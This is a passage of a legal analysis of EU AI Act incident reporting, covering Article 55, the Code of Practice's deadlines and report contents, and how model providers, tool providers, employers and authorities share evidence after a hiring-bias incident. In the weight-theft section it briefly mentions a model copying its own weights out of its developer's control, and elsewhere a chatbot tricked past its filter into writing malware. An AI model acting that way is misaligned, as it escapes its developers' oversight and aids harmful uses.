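Now suppose that DispatchCo reacts quickly but in the wrong order. On the afternoon of 7 March, an engineer guesses that whispering is the problem, adjusts the tool and installs the new version for every customer, overwriting the old one. The update may save lives. But when the authority asks for a demonstration two days later, the tool ranks the woman's call as urgent, and nobody can show whether the old version failed to do so because of her whispering, her accent or a poor phone line. If the real cause was her accent, the update may have fixed this one recording and left other callers at risk, and the authority would have lost its best chance of discovering that the tool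 discriminated.

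## Reporting an incident with a systemic-risk model under Article 55

Article 55 covers incident reporting for systemic-risk models in one sentence, compared with the eleven paragraphs of Article 73 for high-risk systems, and leaves most practical questions unanswered. The Code of Practice answers many of them for the companies that have signed it.

### What the Act requires

Article 55(1)(c), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" the "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They report to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national competent authorities. The AI Omnibus left this provision unchanged.

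The GDPR also uses "without undue delay" for data breaches, but adds that a company should notify the authority within 72 hours where feasible. Article 55 has no such limit and does not specify when the delay begins. If ModelCo takes six weeks to find out whether its model contributed to a death, it can argue that the investigation made the delay necessary. The AI Office can answer that ModelCo should have reported its suspicion in the first week. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a news report from September 2026, also describes the law as not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to trigger the duty.

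"As appropriate" leaves ModelCo to judge whether to inform national authorities, and which ones. Suppose an update to its model makes hiring tools in ten countries score women lower. ModelCo might write to all ten authorities, to the one where its EU representative has an office, or to none. Recital 115 is stricter because it lists national competent authorities without the qualification, but the article prevails. The Code uses "as applicable" instead, which suggests that some other rule settles the matter, though neither the article nor the Code identifies one.

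### How signatories look for incidents

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which has four measures, fills most of these gaps. Signatories must also give this work enough resources for the severity of the incident and how far their model was involved.

To detect incidents under Measure 9.1, signatories must consider the Code's examples of how to monitor a model after release and review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. These sources work well for deaths and cyberattacks, which somebody usually notices, but badly for bias in hiring, because rejected applicants see only their own rejections. Research papers are probably the most useful source on hiring bias, since outside researchers can test a model for it themselves.

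Signatories must also make it easier for customers, users and others to report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels, "if available". Read literally, "if available" means that a signatory without a channel does not have to create one. Telling ModelCo about an incident does not release ToolCo from its own duty under Article 73.

According to the recitals of the Code, this work has to start before anything goes wrong because information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and may have been lost or overwritten by the time a company hears of the harm. Article 55 implies the same requirement, since a provider can hardly "keep track of" events it never recorded.

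### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material that shows the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do;
7. what it recommends the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
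9. connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

The first seven items go into the initial report, and the last two can follow later. Signatories provide what they know, note what they do not yet know, and remove anything that other EU law forbids them to disclose. The seventh item is unusual because the company uses it to advise its regulator. After a theft of model weights, for example, ModelCo might recommend that the AI Office warn other developers who use the same data centre.

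The root cause analysis suits some incidents much better than others. If a criminal gets a chatbot to write malicious software, the signatory can describe the conversation and show which trick got past the filter. With biased hiring, each score may look plausible on its own and the bias appears only across thousands of them, so ModelCo would have to report a statistical pattern. It may also find that no safeguard failed, because biased hiring is not one of the four risks the Code mainly directs signatories towards: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

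The Code probably covers hiring bias, even though its recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of systemic risk. Measure 9.3 expressly sets a deadline for reporting infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which would be pointless if signatories could ignore them. The emphasis on systemic risk has more effect on how signatories follow up on an incident. They investigate it "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". If the incident suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable, they must reassess their Framework, the document that describes how they manage such risks. An incident with another company's similar model can trigger the same reassessment.

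### When the reports are due

Under Measure 9.3 of the Code, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. These are outer limits, since the Act still requires signatories to report "without undue delay". The Code allows signatories to miss these deadlines "in exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

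The reporting deadline is counted from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, but the duty to report depends on knowing or reasonably suspecting that the involvement led to the harm. These can happen at different times. Suppose a man dies after following medical advice from a chatbot that another firm built on ModelCo's model. ModelCo learns on 10 March that the chatbot used its model, and on 25 March a coroner finds that the advice contributed to the death. The ten-day deadline falls on 20 March, five days before the coroner's finding.

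If ModelCo had no reason to suspect a link until 25 March, the sensible reading is that the ten days start on that date, since otherwise the deadline would have expired before the duty arose. But a death soon after dangerous advice usually justifies a suspicion, so a cautious signatory would report by 20 March and note that the cause was uncertain.

Signatories send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory therefore largely decides when the intermediate reports stop, though the AI Office can disagree.

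Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

### A theft of model weights

Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches, but signatories of the Code report them anyway. Suppose ModelCo discovers on Wednesday 3 March 2027 that an intruder has copied its model's weights:

| Date (2027) | Step |
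|---|---|
| 3 March | ModelCo discovers the theft. |
| 8 March | Last day for the initial report, which ModelCo files that day. |
| 5 April | First intermediate report due. |
| 3 May | Second intermediate report due. |
| 14 May | ModelCo has closed the weakness, assessed what the thief could do with the model and taken measures against it. |
| 13 July | Last day for the final report. |

ModelCo cannot get the copies back, and the stolen model may remain dangerous for years. This does not keep the case open forever, because the definition of a resolved incident includes the words "if possible".

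The same five-day limit applies to cyberattacks and to a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The Code's examples leave little doubt that theft of a model is covered, although Measure 9.3 refers to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", which better fits an attack carried out with the model's help. The measure gives no threshold for a "serious" breach, so a signatory must judge whether, for example, the loss of an old and much weaker version of its model qualifies.

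These reports would be valuable even if the Act's definition does not cover them. Article 55, point (d), requires providers to protect their models and physical infrastructure adequately against attack. A theft is strong evidence that the protection may have been inadequate, and the AI Office is unlikely to learn about it from anyone but the provider.

### The Commission's template

The fields in the Commission's template of 4 November 2025 follow Commitment 9, and Digital Policy Alert describes the form as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said it would promote consistent and transparent reporting.

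The form may lack a field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final. The firm act legal remarked that "one would expect" such a field, which implies that it did not find one. Without one, an official who opened ModelCo's April report would have to compare it with the March version to see what had changed.

The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), does have such a field. It also asks for the authority's reference number, the date of detection and a separate "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". The Act's term is "provider", so "manufacturer" looks like a leftover from medical device forms. The separate date lets an authority see how long the provider took to decide that an event was reportable.

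The Code's recitals say that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. According to act legal, this principle resembles the GDPR's approach to data breaches, where a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold. It does not give a company immunity, because a thorough root cause analysis may explain exactly how a safeguard failed, and the AI Office could treat those facts as evidence of a breach. A court hearing a victim's claim for damages could do the same if it obtained the report.

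### The two tracks side by side

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (the Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadlines | the Act | a voluntary code |
| Recipient | authority of the Member State where the incident occurred | AI Office and, "as applicable", national authorities |
| Days run from awareness of | the serious incident | the model's involvement in it |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
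| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| First report | may be incomplete | items 1 to 7, as far as known |
| Later reports | a complete report, with no date | every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
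| Required contents | no list in the Act, only a draft form | nine items |
| Changes to the technology | inform the authority before an investigation that alters the system | no equivalent rule |
| Records of the incident | no period in Article 73 | at least five years |

Providers that report to the AI Office under Article 75(1a) follow the Article 73 column, apart from the recipient.

The deadlines for system providers and model providers have more similar starting points than they seem to, because a system provider is hardly aware of a serious incident until it has facts that point to its own system. The difference mainly protects model providers, who may read about a harm weeks before they learn that the product used their model.

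The treatment of widespread infringements is harder to defend. If a biased update to ModelCo's model affects hiring in ten countries, a tool provider may have only two days to report, while ModelCo has 15. Yet the model is the common cause, and a fault in a model spreads across borders more easily than a fault in one product. The Code may omit widespread infringements because its deadlines follow the harms listed in Article 3(49), and the Act defines "widespread infringement" elsewhere.

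The Code covers cybersecurity breaches more broadly than the rules for high-risk systems do, because a stolen systemic-risk model may help with attacks that its developer's safeguards would have blocked, while stolen hiring software is useful mainly for ranking CVs.

The Code also requires more follow-up. Unlike Article 73, Article 55 sets no deadline for the authority to take measures, so the monthly reports at least ensure regular updates on a case. The reports probably have to be detailed because of the same distance from the harm. A market surveillance authority can inspect the tool and talk to the employer in its own country, but the AI Office depends much more on the developer's account.

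Article 73 is stricter than Commitment 9 about preserving evidence. Commitment 9 requires ModelCo to document an incident but does not prohibit it from changing or withdrawing the model before the AI Office has seen it. Documentation of the old outputs may be enough to investigate a single dangerous conversation, but investigators would want to run the old version again if a bias appears only across thousands of scores.

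Under the Code, signatories must keep for five years all the relevant information they gather about an incident. Article 73 has no equivalent requirement. Other articles require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but automatic logs for as little as six months, and a discrimination case can easily take longer than six months.

Both columns can apply to the same company, for example if ModelCo also sells its own hiring tool. Latham & Watkins advises such companies to align their reporting processes. In practice, ModelCo should use the earlier starting date and the shorter deadline, preserve the old version, and prepare one set of facts for both reports.

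### From the third draft to the final text

The incident commitment went through several drafts. The third draft, from March 2025, had 16 commitments for systemic-risk models, and the final chapter has ten. By then the drafters had dropped key performance indicators, which the Act suggests for such codes "as appropriate", and made the reporting commitments more precise instead.

The final version of Commitment 9 sets deadlines and required contents for reports but includes no measure of success. A signatory could submit every report on time and still miss most of the incidents its model causes. An indicator such as the share of incidents that a company found before outsiders did would have revealed this problem, though a company could improve that figure by searching outside sources less thoroughly.

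### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, in August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, and does not explain the difference. It adds that xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter may never matter to most of the other companies listed, which are smaller, because it applies only to systemic-risk models.

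Meta declined to sign and claimed that the Code restricts innovation, according to Kroet. TechInformed noted that the first list contained no companies based in China, and the Commission's list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot either. Article 55 still applies to any systemic-risk model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based.

### What the Code is worth in law

Model providers can show compliance with the Act in three ways. The strongest is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the EU's request, because a provider that does so is legally presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

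Until the AI Omnibus removed the power in July 2026, the Commission could also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not specify what this would mean for companies that had not signed. In the recitals of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council reason that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, have already confirmed that this Code is adequate.

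The amendment removed the approval procedure, but Article 55(2) still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code. Read strictly, it might require even signatories to prove compliance by other means. The recital says providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", so this is probably what "approved" now means. The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns companies' representatives in the EU, but this must be a mistake for Article 55(2).

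Signing the code of practice still has practical value. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a signatory that misses a deadline loses much of the benefit of signing.

A company that has not signed the Code has to design its own procedure and persuade the Commission that it works. It could follow Commitment 9 anyway or set different deadlines, but it would struggle to defend very long ones. If it took 30 days to report a death, the AI Office could point out that both Article 73 and the Code allow ten, and ask why a longer delay was not "undue". The company would have a much stronger case for not reporting a theft of model weights that has harmed nobody, because it never promised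 to report such breaches.

If the AI Office found the Code inadequate, the Commission could narrow this gap by setting common rules for all providers under Article 56(9).

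## How companies in the supply chain exchange evidence after an incident

By 22 May 2028, ToolCo knows that its hiring tool deducts points for career breaks and that the supermarket chain interviewed far fewer women than men. It does not know what causes the deduction. The chain may have asked for "uninterrupted retail experience" in its job descriptions, ToolCo may have instructed the model to reward steady employment, or ModelCo's model may mark down career breaks without being instructed to. The three companies hold the records that would show which explanation is right, but the Act gives them very unequal rights to see each other's records.

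### What each company holds

| Company | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | CVs, job descriptions, interview decisions, complaints | how the tool calculates a score |
| ToolCo | its instructions to the model, scoring settings, logs, scores from all its customers | interview decisions; what ModelCo changed in the model, and when |
| ModelCo | training data, test results, the history of model versions | how ToolCo turns the model's answers into rankings; whom the chain interviewed |

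ToolCo can find much of the answer by experiment. Suppose it writes 500 pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a two-year career break. It scores them with the chain's job description and then with a neutral one, and the deduction stays the same, which rules out the chain's wording. It then varies the instructions and the model:

| Average deduction for a career break (out of 100 points) | ToolCo's instructions | Plain instructions |
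|---|---|---|
| ModelCo's model | 9 | 1 |
| Another company's model | 2 | 1 |

The large deduction appears only when ToolCo's instructions are combined with ModelCo's model. Under the but-for test in the European Commission's draft guidance, both are causes, and either company could remove the deduction. But if ModelCo tested its model with plain instructions, it would find a deduction of one point and probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

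ToolCo still depends on ModelCo to find out whether a recent update introduced the problem and whether other companies' tools have it too.

Invented CVs also avoid a legal problem with real ones. To prove bias against applicants of North African origin, ToolCo might need data on their ethnicity. The safeguards in the European Union's new Article 4a bar other parties from accessing such data, so ToolCo could give ModelCo overall totals but not individual records. Unless another law allows ToolCo to keep the data, it must delete them once it has corrected the bias, so a quick repair could leave a later court without some of its best evidence. Article 4a does not restrict the data on women, because sex is not one of the GDPR's special categories.

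### The chain and ToolCo

Under Article 26(5) of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the chain must monitor the tool and, where relevant, inform ToolCo. If the chain has reason to think that normal use of the tool may put fundamental rights at risk, it must alert the authority and either ToolCo or its distributor, and stop using the tool. This duty can arise earlier than the duty to report a serious incident, because the chain does not need to have identified an infringement. Article 20 then requires ToolCo to investigate the causes of the risk together with the chain.

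A rejected applicant can also start the exchange, because Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The chain does not understand the score, so it would have to ask ToolCo to explain it. If several women ask for explanations, that could be an early sign of bias.

ToolCo is less certain to get the interview decisions. Article 72 requires it to collect data on how its tool performs, but describes this as data that "may be provided by deployers", so the chain could probably refuse to hand over its figures unless the contract required it to.

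### What ToolCo can demand from ModelCo

Article 53(1)(b), in force since August 2025, requires ModelCo to document its model for companies that intend to build on it. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. ModelCo must also keep a fuller file, based on Annex XI, but it has to show that file only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request. Most of what a bias investigation needs is in the fuller file:

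| Information | Minimum for ToolCo | File for authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use | yes | yes |
| Type and origin of training data, and how ModelCo curated it | yes | yes |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | no | yes |
| Evaluation results | no | yes, in more detail for systemic-risk models |

Beyond this minimum, ModelCo's documentation must give ToolCo a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable it to comply with the Act. The Act requires ToolCo to investigate a serious incident, so ToolCo can argue that it is entitled to any bias results it needs for the investigation. ModelCo could reply that the article covers information for building a product, not for explaining a failure years later, and that the article protects trade secrets. ToolCo has the better argument, because ModelCo must keep the documentation up to date,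 but ToolCo may not win the argument before its report is due.

Signatories of the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* have promised to answer requests for necessary additional information within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. If ToolCo asked on 22 May, ModelCo could reply as late as 5 June, the day before ToolCo's reporting deadline. After a death, the ten-day limit could expire before the answer arrived. ToolCo should therefore expect to file its first report without ModelCo's help. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, has not made this promise.

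If ModelCo refuses to provide the information, ToolCo can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2). The complaint must set out the facts, the provision ToolCo thinks ModelCo broke, and why. It could improve the documentation for later incidents but would rarely produce an answer within 15 days.

Article 25(4) suits incidents better. It requires a provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to sign a written agreement that specifies the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of supplies, which removes any doubt that ModelCo is covered. Technical access is probably the most useful item, because ToolCo cannot rerun its 500 pairs of CVs with documents alone.

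Article 25(4) is weak because it leaves the contract terms to the two companies. ModelCo sells to thousands of customers on standard terms, and ToolCo is probably too small to change them. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act provides for fines on "providers and operators" that breach Article 25(4), so an authority could in principle fine ToolCo for an inadequate contract that ModelCo wrote. Article 25(4) is also postponed to December 2027, and it does not cover exempt older tools.

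### Whether the two companies must warn each other

ToolCo has no express duty to tell ModelCo about the incident. Article 20 requires ToolCo to inform distributors, deployers, importers and authorised representatives when its system does not comply with the Act, and Article 73 adds the authorities. Neither article mentions the supplier of the model. The agreement under Article 25(4) does not fill this gap, because it is meant to help ToolCo comply, not ModelCo. ToolCo may have to contact ModelCo if it cannot otherwise complete its investigation, but in the experiment ToolCo found the deduction by itself and could remove it by rewording its instructions.

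ToolCo also has reasons to say nothing. It might have to admit that it broke ModelCo's terms of use, and ModelCo could cut off its access. Signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators who test their models under certain conditions, but the Code includes no such promise to customers who report a problem.

ModelCo therefore depends on its own monitoring. If ModelCo sells a hiring tool itself, the Code requires it to monitor its model in that product. For other companies' products, the Code only gives examples of methods, such as user feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. ModelCo might learn from logs that a customer was scoring CVs, but not that the chain then rejected more women. The Code also directs this monitoring towards systemic risk, so a signatory could focus mostly on cyberattacks and still comply.

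ToolCo has a stronger claim to a warning from ModelCo. Suppose ModelCo discovers in March 2028 that its January update makes the model penalise career breaks. This is a limitation of the model, so ModelCo should add it to its documentation under Article 53(1)(b). But the article only requires ModelCo to make the documentation available, not to alert existing customers, and ToolCo may not look at it again until something goes wrong. ModelCo's report under Article 55 would go to the AI Office, not to ToolCo.

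Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, expressly requires the original provider of an AI system to pass on "known limitations and failure modes" when another company takes the system over. If ToolCo had turned ModelCo's general chatbot into a hiring tool, ModelCo would owe it this information, unless ModelCo had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. But ToolCo built on the model instead, so it has to rely on its contract and the documentation. There seems to be no good reason for the difference, since a hidden fault is just as hard to find in a model as in a chatbot.

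### When one failure leads to two reports, one or none

The number of reports depends on the age of the tool, the size of the model and what the companies tell each other:

| Situation | ToolCo reports | ModelCo reports | What the authorities would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, systemic-risk model, ToolCo warns ModelCo | yes | yes | a single account of the cause, unless the companies compare their evidence |
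| New tool, systemic-risk model, ModelCo hears nothing | yes | no | whether tools by other companies have the same fault |
| New tool, smaller model | yes | no | ModelCo's own tests and version history |
| Exempt older tool, systemic-risk model, ModelCo learns of the bias from a researcher | no | yes | which employers used the scores, and who lost interviews |
| Exempt older tool, smaller model | no | no | everything |

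ToolCo must report even if the model was at fault, because its system led to the harm and Article 73 makes no exception for faults in a component. ModelCo should probably report too, even if the fault lies in ToolCo's instructions and the model only followed them, because the Code does not require a malfunction.

Two reports can still leave the cause unclear. ToolCo might write, from its own tests, that the model penalises career breaks, while ModelCo writes, from tests with plain instructions, that its model shows no significant bias. Both statements would be accurate, but neither company would have reported that the fault arises only when this model is combined with particular instructions. Under the Code, signatories have to provide a root cause analysis only "to the best of their knowledge", and ModelCo has to document how its model fits into other products only as far as it knows. A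 signatory that never asks its customers for information can therefore meet both standards while reporting very little.

If only ModelCo reports, it may struggle to show that an infringement occurred, because tests of the model do not show how employers used the scores. ModelCo would need ToolCo's customer list and the employers' interview figures. ToolCo would have little reason to provide them, since it has no reporting duty in that case.

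### Models with published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If ModelCo does this and ToolCo runs the model on its own servers, ModelCo cannot see or log the requests and may not know that ToolCo exists. It also cannot warn ToolCo directly or fix ToolCo's copy. If the model carries systemic risk, ModelCo must still keep track of serious incidents, but it has to rely on public forums, research papers and people who contact it.

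Published weights make some evidence easier for ToolCo to keep. It can store the exact version of the model that ranked the applicants and rerun it years later, whereas a developer that sells access online can retire a version at any time. The Code requires signatories to keep old versions of a model's documentation for ten years, but the documentation is not enough to rerun the model.

The Act treats developers of open-source general-purpose models inconsistently. Article 53(2) exempts them from the documentation duties if the licence is free and open, they publish information on the model's architecture and use, and the model carries no systemic risk. But the open-source exception in Article 25(4) does not cover general-purpose models, so the same developer must still have a written agreement with ToolCo. The developer can hardly negotiate one with every company that downloads the model.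 A licence setting out what information and help the developer offers might be enough, but most of ToolCo's questions would arise after an incident, when it would need someone to answer them.

A hosting company and ToolCo itself may also hold evidence. If ToolCo pays a hosting company to run the model, that company supplies a service, so Article 25(4) covers it too, and their agreement can require it to keep logs. If ToolCo trained the model further on past hiring decisions, the bias may come from those decisions. ToolCo then holds the most important training data itself and may have become the provider of the modified model.

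### Contract terms that would close the gaps

A contract could give ToolCo and ModelCo most of the rights that the Act leaves out. The most useful terms would be:

- **Warnings in both directions.** Each company tells the other within 24 hours if it suspects that the model contributed to a serious incident. The draft guidance already expects deployers to alert providers that quickly.
- **Faster answers.** ModelCo answers urgent questions about an incident within three days instead of 14.
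- **A frozen version.** ModelCo announces updates in advance and, after a warning, keeps the old version available for testing until the investigation ends.
- **Longer storage.** Both companies keep the relevant logs after a warning. The Act's six-month minimum for logs applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems, not to ModelCo as a model supplier.
- **Shared tests.** ToolCo gives ModelCo its invented CVs and the instructions it used, so that both can run the same test without exchanging applicants' data.
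- **Permission to report.** Each company may name the other and pass on its evidence to the authorities, and ModelCo may not cut off ToolCo's access for reporting in good faith.

ToolCo would also need its contract with the supermarket chain to require data such as monthly totals of applicants and interviews by sex. The chain may resist because these figures could reveal its own discrimination, but without them ToolCo can compare only scores.

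Article 25(4) allows the AI Office to publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help small companies. The part about these terms lists contracts for tools, services, components and processes but not AI models, because the European Union amended only the first half of the paragraph in 2026. The AI Office can probably still cover models, because a model is a component.

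## What the authorities share with each other and what stays apart

If ToolCo and ModelCo do not exchange their evidence, only the authorities can combine it. The Act requires authorities to share news of an incident fairly widely, but seldom the report itself. No database, reference number or form links a report about a hiring tool to a report about the model inside it. The arrangements for high-risk systems have not yet been used, because reporting about those systems probably starts only in December 2027.

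### From a national authority to the Commission

When ToolCo reports the discrimination in Belgium, the Belgian authority must notify the Article 77 bodies under Article 73(7) and the Commission under Article 73(11). The authority also has seven days to take measures under Article 73(8), which Osborne Clarke reproduces.

The authority must inform the Article 77 bodies but does not have to send them a copy of the report. The seven-day deadline applies even if those bodies have not replied. An authority that knows more about product safety than about discrimination may therefore have to decide what to do about ToolCo's tool before an equality body has given its opinion. If the authority later evaluates the tool formally and finds a risk to fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to cooperate fully with the equality body.

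The Commission probably receives only a summary. Article 73(11) refers to Article 20 of the general market surveillance regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, which governs a rapid alert system for dangerous products, and does not require the authority to forward the report. For a toy, such an alert identifies the product, its supply chain, the risk and the measures taken. From an equivalent notice about ToolCo, the Commission would learn that a hiring tool had disadvantaged women in Belgium, but probably not the interview rates or the results of ToolCo's tests. If ToolCo had not named ModelCo's model, the notice could hardly name it either.

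A clear advantage of the alert system is that alerts also reach the authorities of other Member States. It is uncertain how well the system will suit AI incidents, partly because it exists to announce measures against a product, whereas Article 73(11) requires a notice even when the authority has taken no action. The Commission's consumer-protection staff have also traditionally run the system, and the AI Office belongs to a different department. A notice to the Commission legally counts as a notice to the AI Office, but no article requires anyone to compare these notices with the reports that model providers send.

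The Belgian authority may have to share fuller information after it completes its evaluation of ToolCo's tool, which could take months. If it finds that the tool breaks the Act and that the problem extends beyond Belgium, it must send the results to the Commission and the other Member States. If it finds that ToolCo met every requirement but the tool is still a risk, perhaps because of the model, Article 82 requires it to immediately share details that include the tool's origin and supply chain.

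Reports can also go to different authorities within one country. A bank's credit-scoring system normally falls under the financial supervisor, and police systems fall under a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. If ModelCo's model caused bias in a Belgian hiring tool and a Belgian bank's credit scores, two Belgian authorities would each receive one report. The Act requires Member States to "facilitate coordination" between their authorities but leaves the method to them.

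### Reports about systems that the AI Office supervises

Now suppose that ModelCo is an American company with a legal representative in Ireland, and that it sells the hiring tool directly to the supermarket chain. It reports to the AI Office. Under Article 75(1a), in the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Office must "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is situated. The Office therefore sends the information to the Irish authority, even though every rejected applicant applied in Belgium.

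The rule makes sense for enforcement, since the AI Office may need Irish help to inspect ModelCo's premises. It helps the Belgian authority much less, even though that authority still supervises the chain as a deployer. The chain must alert its authority once it has identified a serious incident, so the Belgian authority may depend on reports from the employer that probably discriminated.

Article 75(1a) applies paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 to these reports and leaves out paragraph 11. Applying paragraph 11's duty to notify the Commission to the AI Office would be pointless, but that paragraph also puts every serious incident into the alert system, so leaving it out removes one way for Belgium to learn of an incident. Paragraph 8 still applies and includes the general regulation's notification procedures, so the Office probably has to send an alert if it acts against a serious risk. The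 Office must also notify the Belgian authority before it restricts or withdraws the tool in Belgium. If it settles the matter by persuading ModelCo to change the scoring, neither duty clearly applies.

Paragraph 7 also applies, so the AI Office has to inform Article 77 bodies about infringements of fundamental rights. The amendment does not specify which country's bodies. The Belgian equality body is the sensible choice because the rejected applicants can turn to it, but an official who followed the rule on transmission would write to the Irish one.

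### Reports about models

The model's provider first decides whether to tell national authorities about an incident, because Article 55 requires it to report to them only "as appropriate". The AI Office then decides whether to share the report further, since no article requires it to send a model report to any Member State or to inform an equality body about it.

A signatory of the Code of Practice may give the Office a reason to share information with national authorities. As act legal notes, signatories' incident reports include any recommendations the company has for those authorities. After an update made hiring tools in ten countries biased, ModelCo could recommend that market surveillance authorities check the tools in their markets, though a company worried about its customers might prefer not to.

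| Who learns of the incident | ToolCo's report in Belgium | ModelCo's report on its own tool | ModelCo's report on its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | a notice | receives the report | receives the report |
| Authority where the harm occurred | receives the report | no automatic notice | only if ModelCo or the AI Office decides to tell it |
| Authority where the provider or its representative is based | perhaps an alert | relevant information | only if ModelCo or the AI Office decides to tell it |
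| Equality bodies | the authority must inform them | the AI Office must inform them, but the country is unclear | no duty to inform them |

### What a national authority can ask for

A national authority that wants more than a notice has to ask, and the right procedure depends on who made the product.

When ModelCo sells the tool itself, Article 75(2a) lets the Belgian authority ask the AI Office to assess the matter if the authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect that ModelCo has broken the Act. The request must set out the facts and the provisions concerned, and it goes through Belgium's single point of contact, the authority each country designates to deal with the others. The Office has four months to say whether it will act. If Belgium asked on 1 June 2028, it might not learn until 1 October whether the Office would investigate, and the tool would continue ranking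 applicants in the meantime.

The four months matter less if ModelCo has reported the incident, because the Office then has seven days to take measures. They matter most when ModelCo has not reported it and the Belgian authority has found the problem some other way. If the Office opens proceedings, it tells Belgium about major developments, but not about confidential evidence.

Article 75(3) is the more useful provision for ToolCo's tool. It applies when an authority cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, "despite having made all appropriate efforts" to get it. The AI Office must then supply the information within 30 days. Belgium could use this to get the version history and bias tests that ModelCo refused to give ToolCo.

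The AI Office decides what is relevant, and the test is whether the information helps to establish that ToolCo's tool breaks the Act. Suppose ModelCo has told the Office that its January update made other hiring tools mark women down too. The better reading is that this is relevant, because it helps to identify the cause, which the Belgian authority must know to order the right correction. An official who read the test narrowly could still withhold it on the ground that other firms' tools prove nothing about ToolCo's compliance. The Belgian authority would also have to ask first, and it may not know that ModelCo's report exists.

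Belgium can also ask the Commission, under Article 88(2), to use its powers over ModelCo as a model provider, but that article sets no deadline for a reply. Belgium can ask the Dutch authority for documents that ToolCo keeps in the Netherlands, because the European Union's 2019 regulation requires market surveillance authorities to cooperate and exchange information across borders. The AI Office can ask Belgium for ToolCo's file, because Member States must facilitate the Office's tasks.

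The AI Board is the one place where all these officials regularly meet. It has one representative from each Member State. The AI Office attends without a vote and runs the Board's secretariat. Market surveillance authorities meet in a permanent sub-group, where a Belgian official could mention the career-break problem and learn that a Spanish colleague had seen it too. The Board can also support joint investigations of systems that present a serious risk in at least two countries, if the authorities concerned agree.

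The Board has no right to receive incident reports. Its tasks include advising on how the Act should treat "the serious incident reports referred to in Article 73", but the provision does not mention reports under Article 55. The Act requires national authorities to report to the Commission every year on prohibited AI practices, but has no similar requirement that would give the Board figures on serious incidents.

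### What equality bodies can obtain

An equality body that hears about ToolCo's report can request the rest of the information through the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. The 2026 change to Article 77 that IHREC opposed also widened this right. It now covers "any information or documentation created or maintained" under the Act and is no longer limited to Annex III systems. An incident report in the Belgian authority's files should qualify.

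If the documents do not show whether anyone broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool. The authority must then involve the equality body closely in the test. This could be the most valuable part of Article 77 for a hiring case. The equality body would know which comparison matters legally, such as between men and women with the same experience but different career breaks, and the authority could make ToolCo run it.

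ModelCo's report about its model is much harder for the equality body to get. The Belgian authority does not have it and cannot force ModelCo to hand it over, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models. The equality body would have to persuade the Belgian authority to make a request under Article 75(3), and the AI Office would have to consider the report relevant to ToolCo's compliance.

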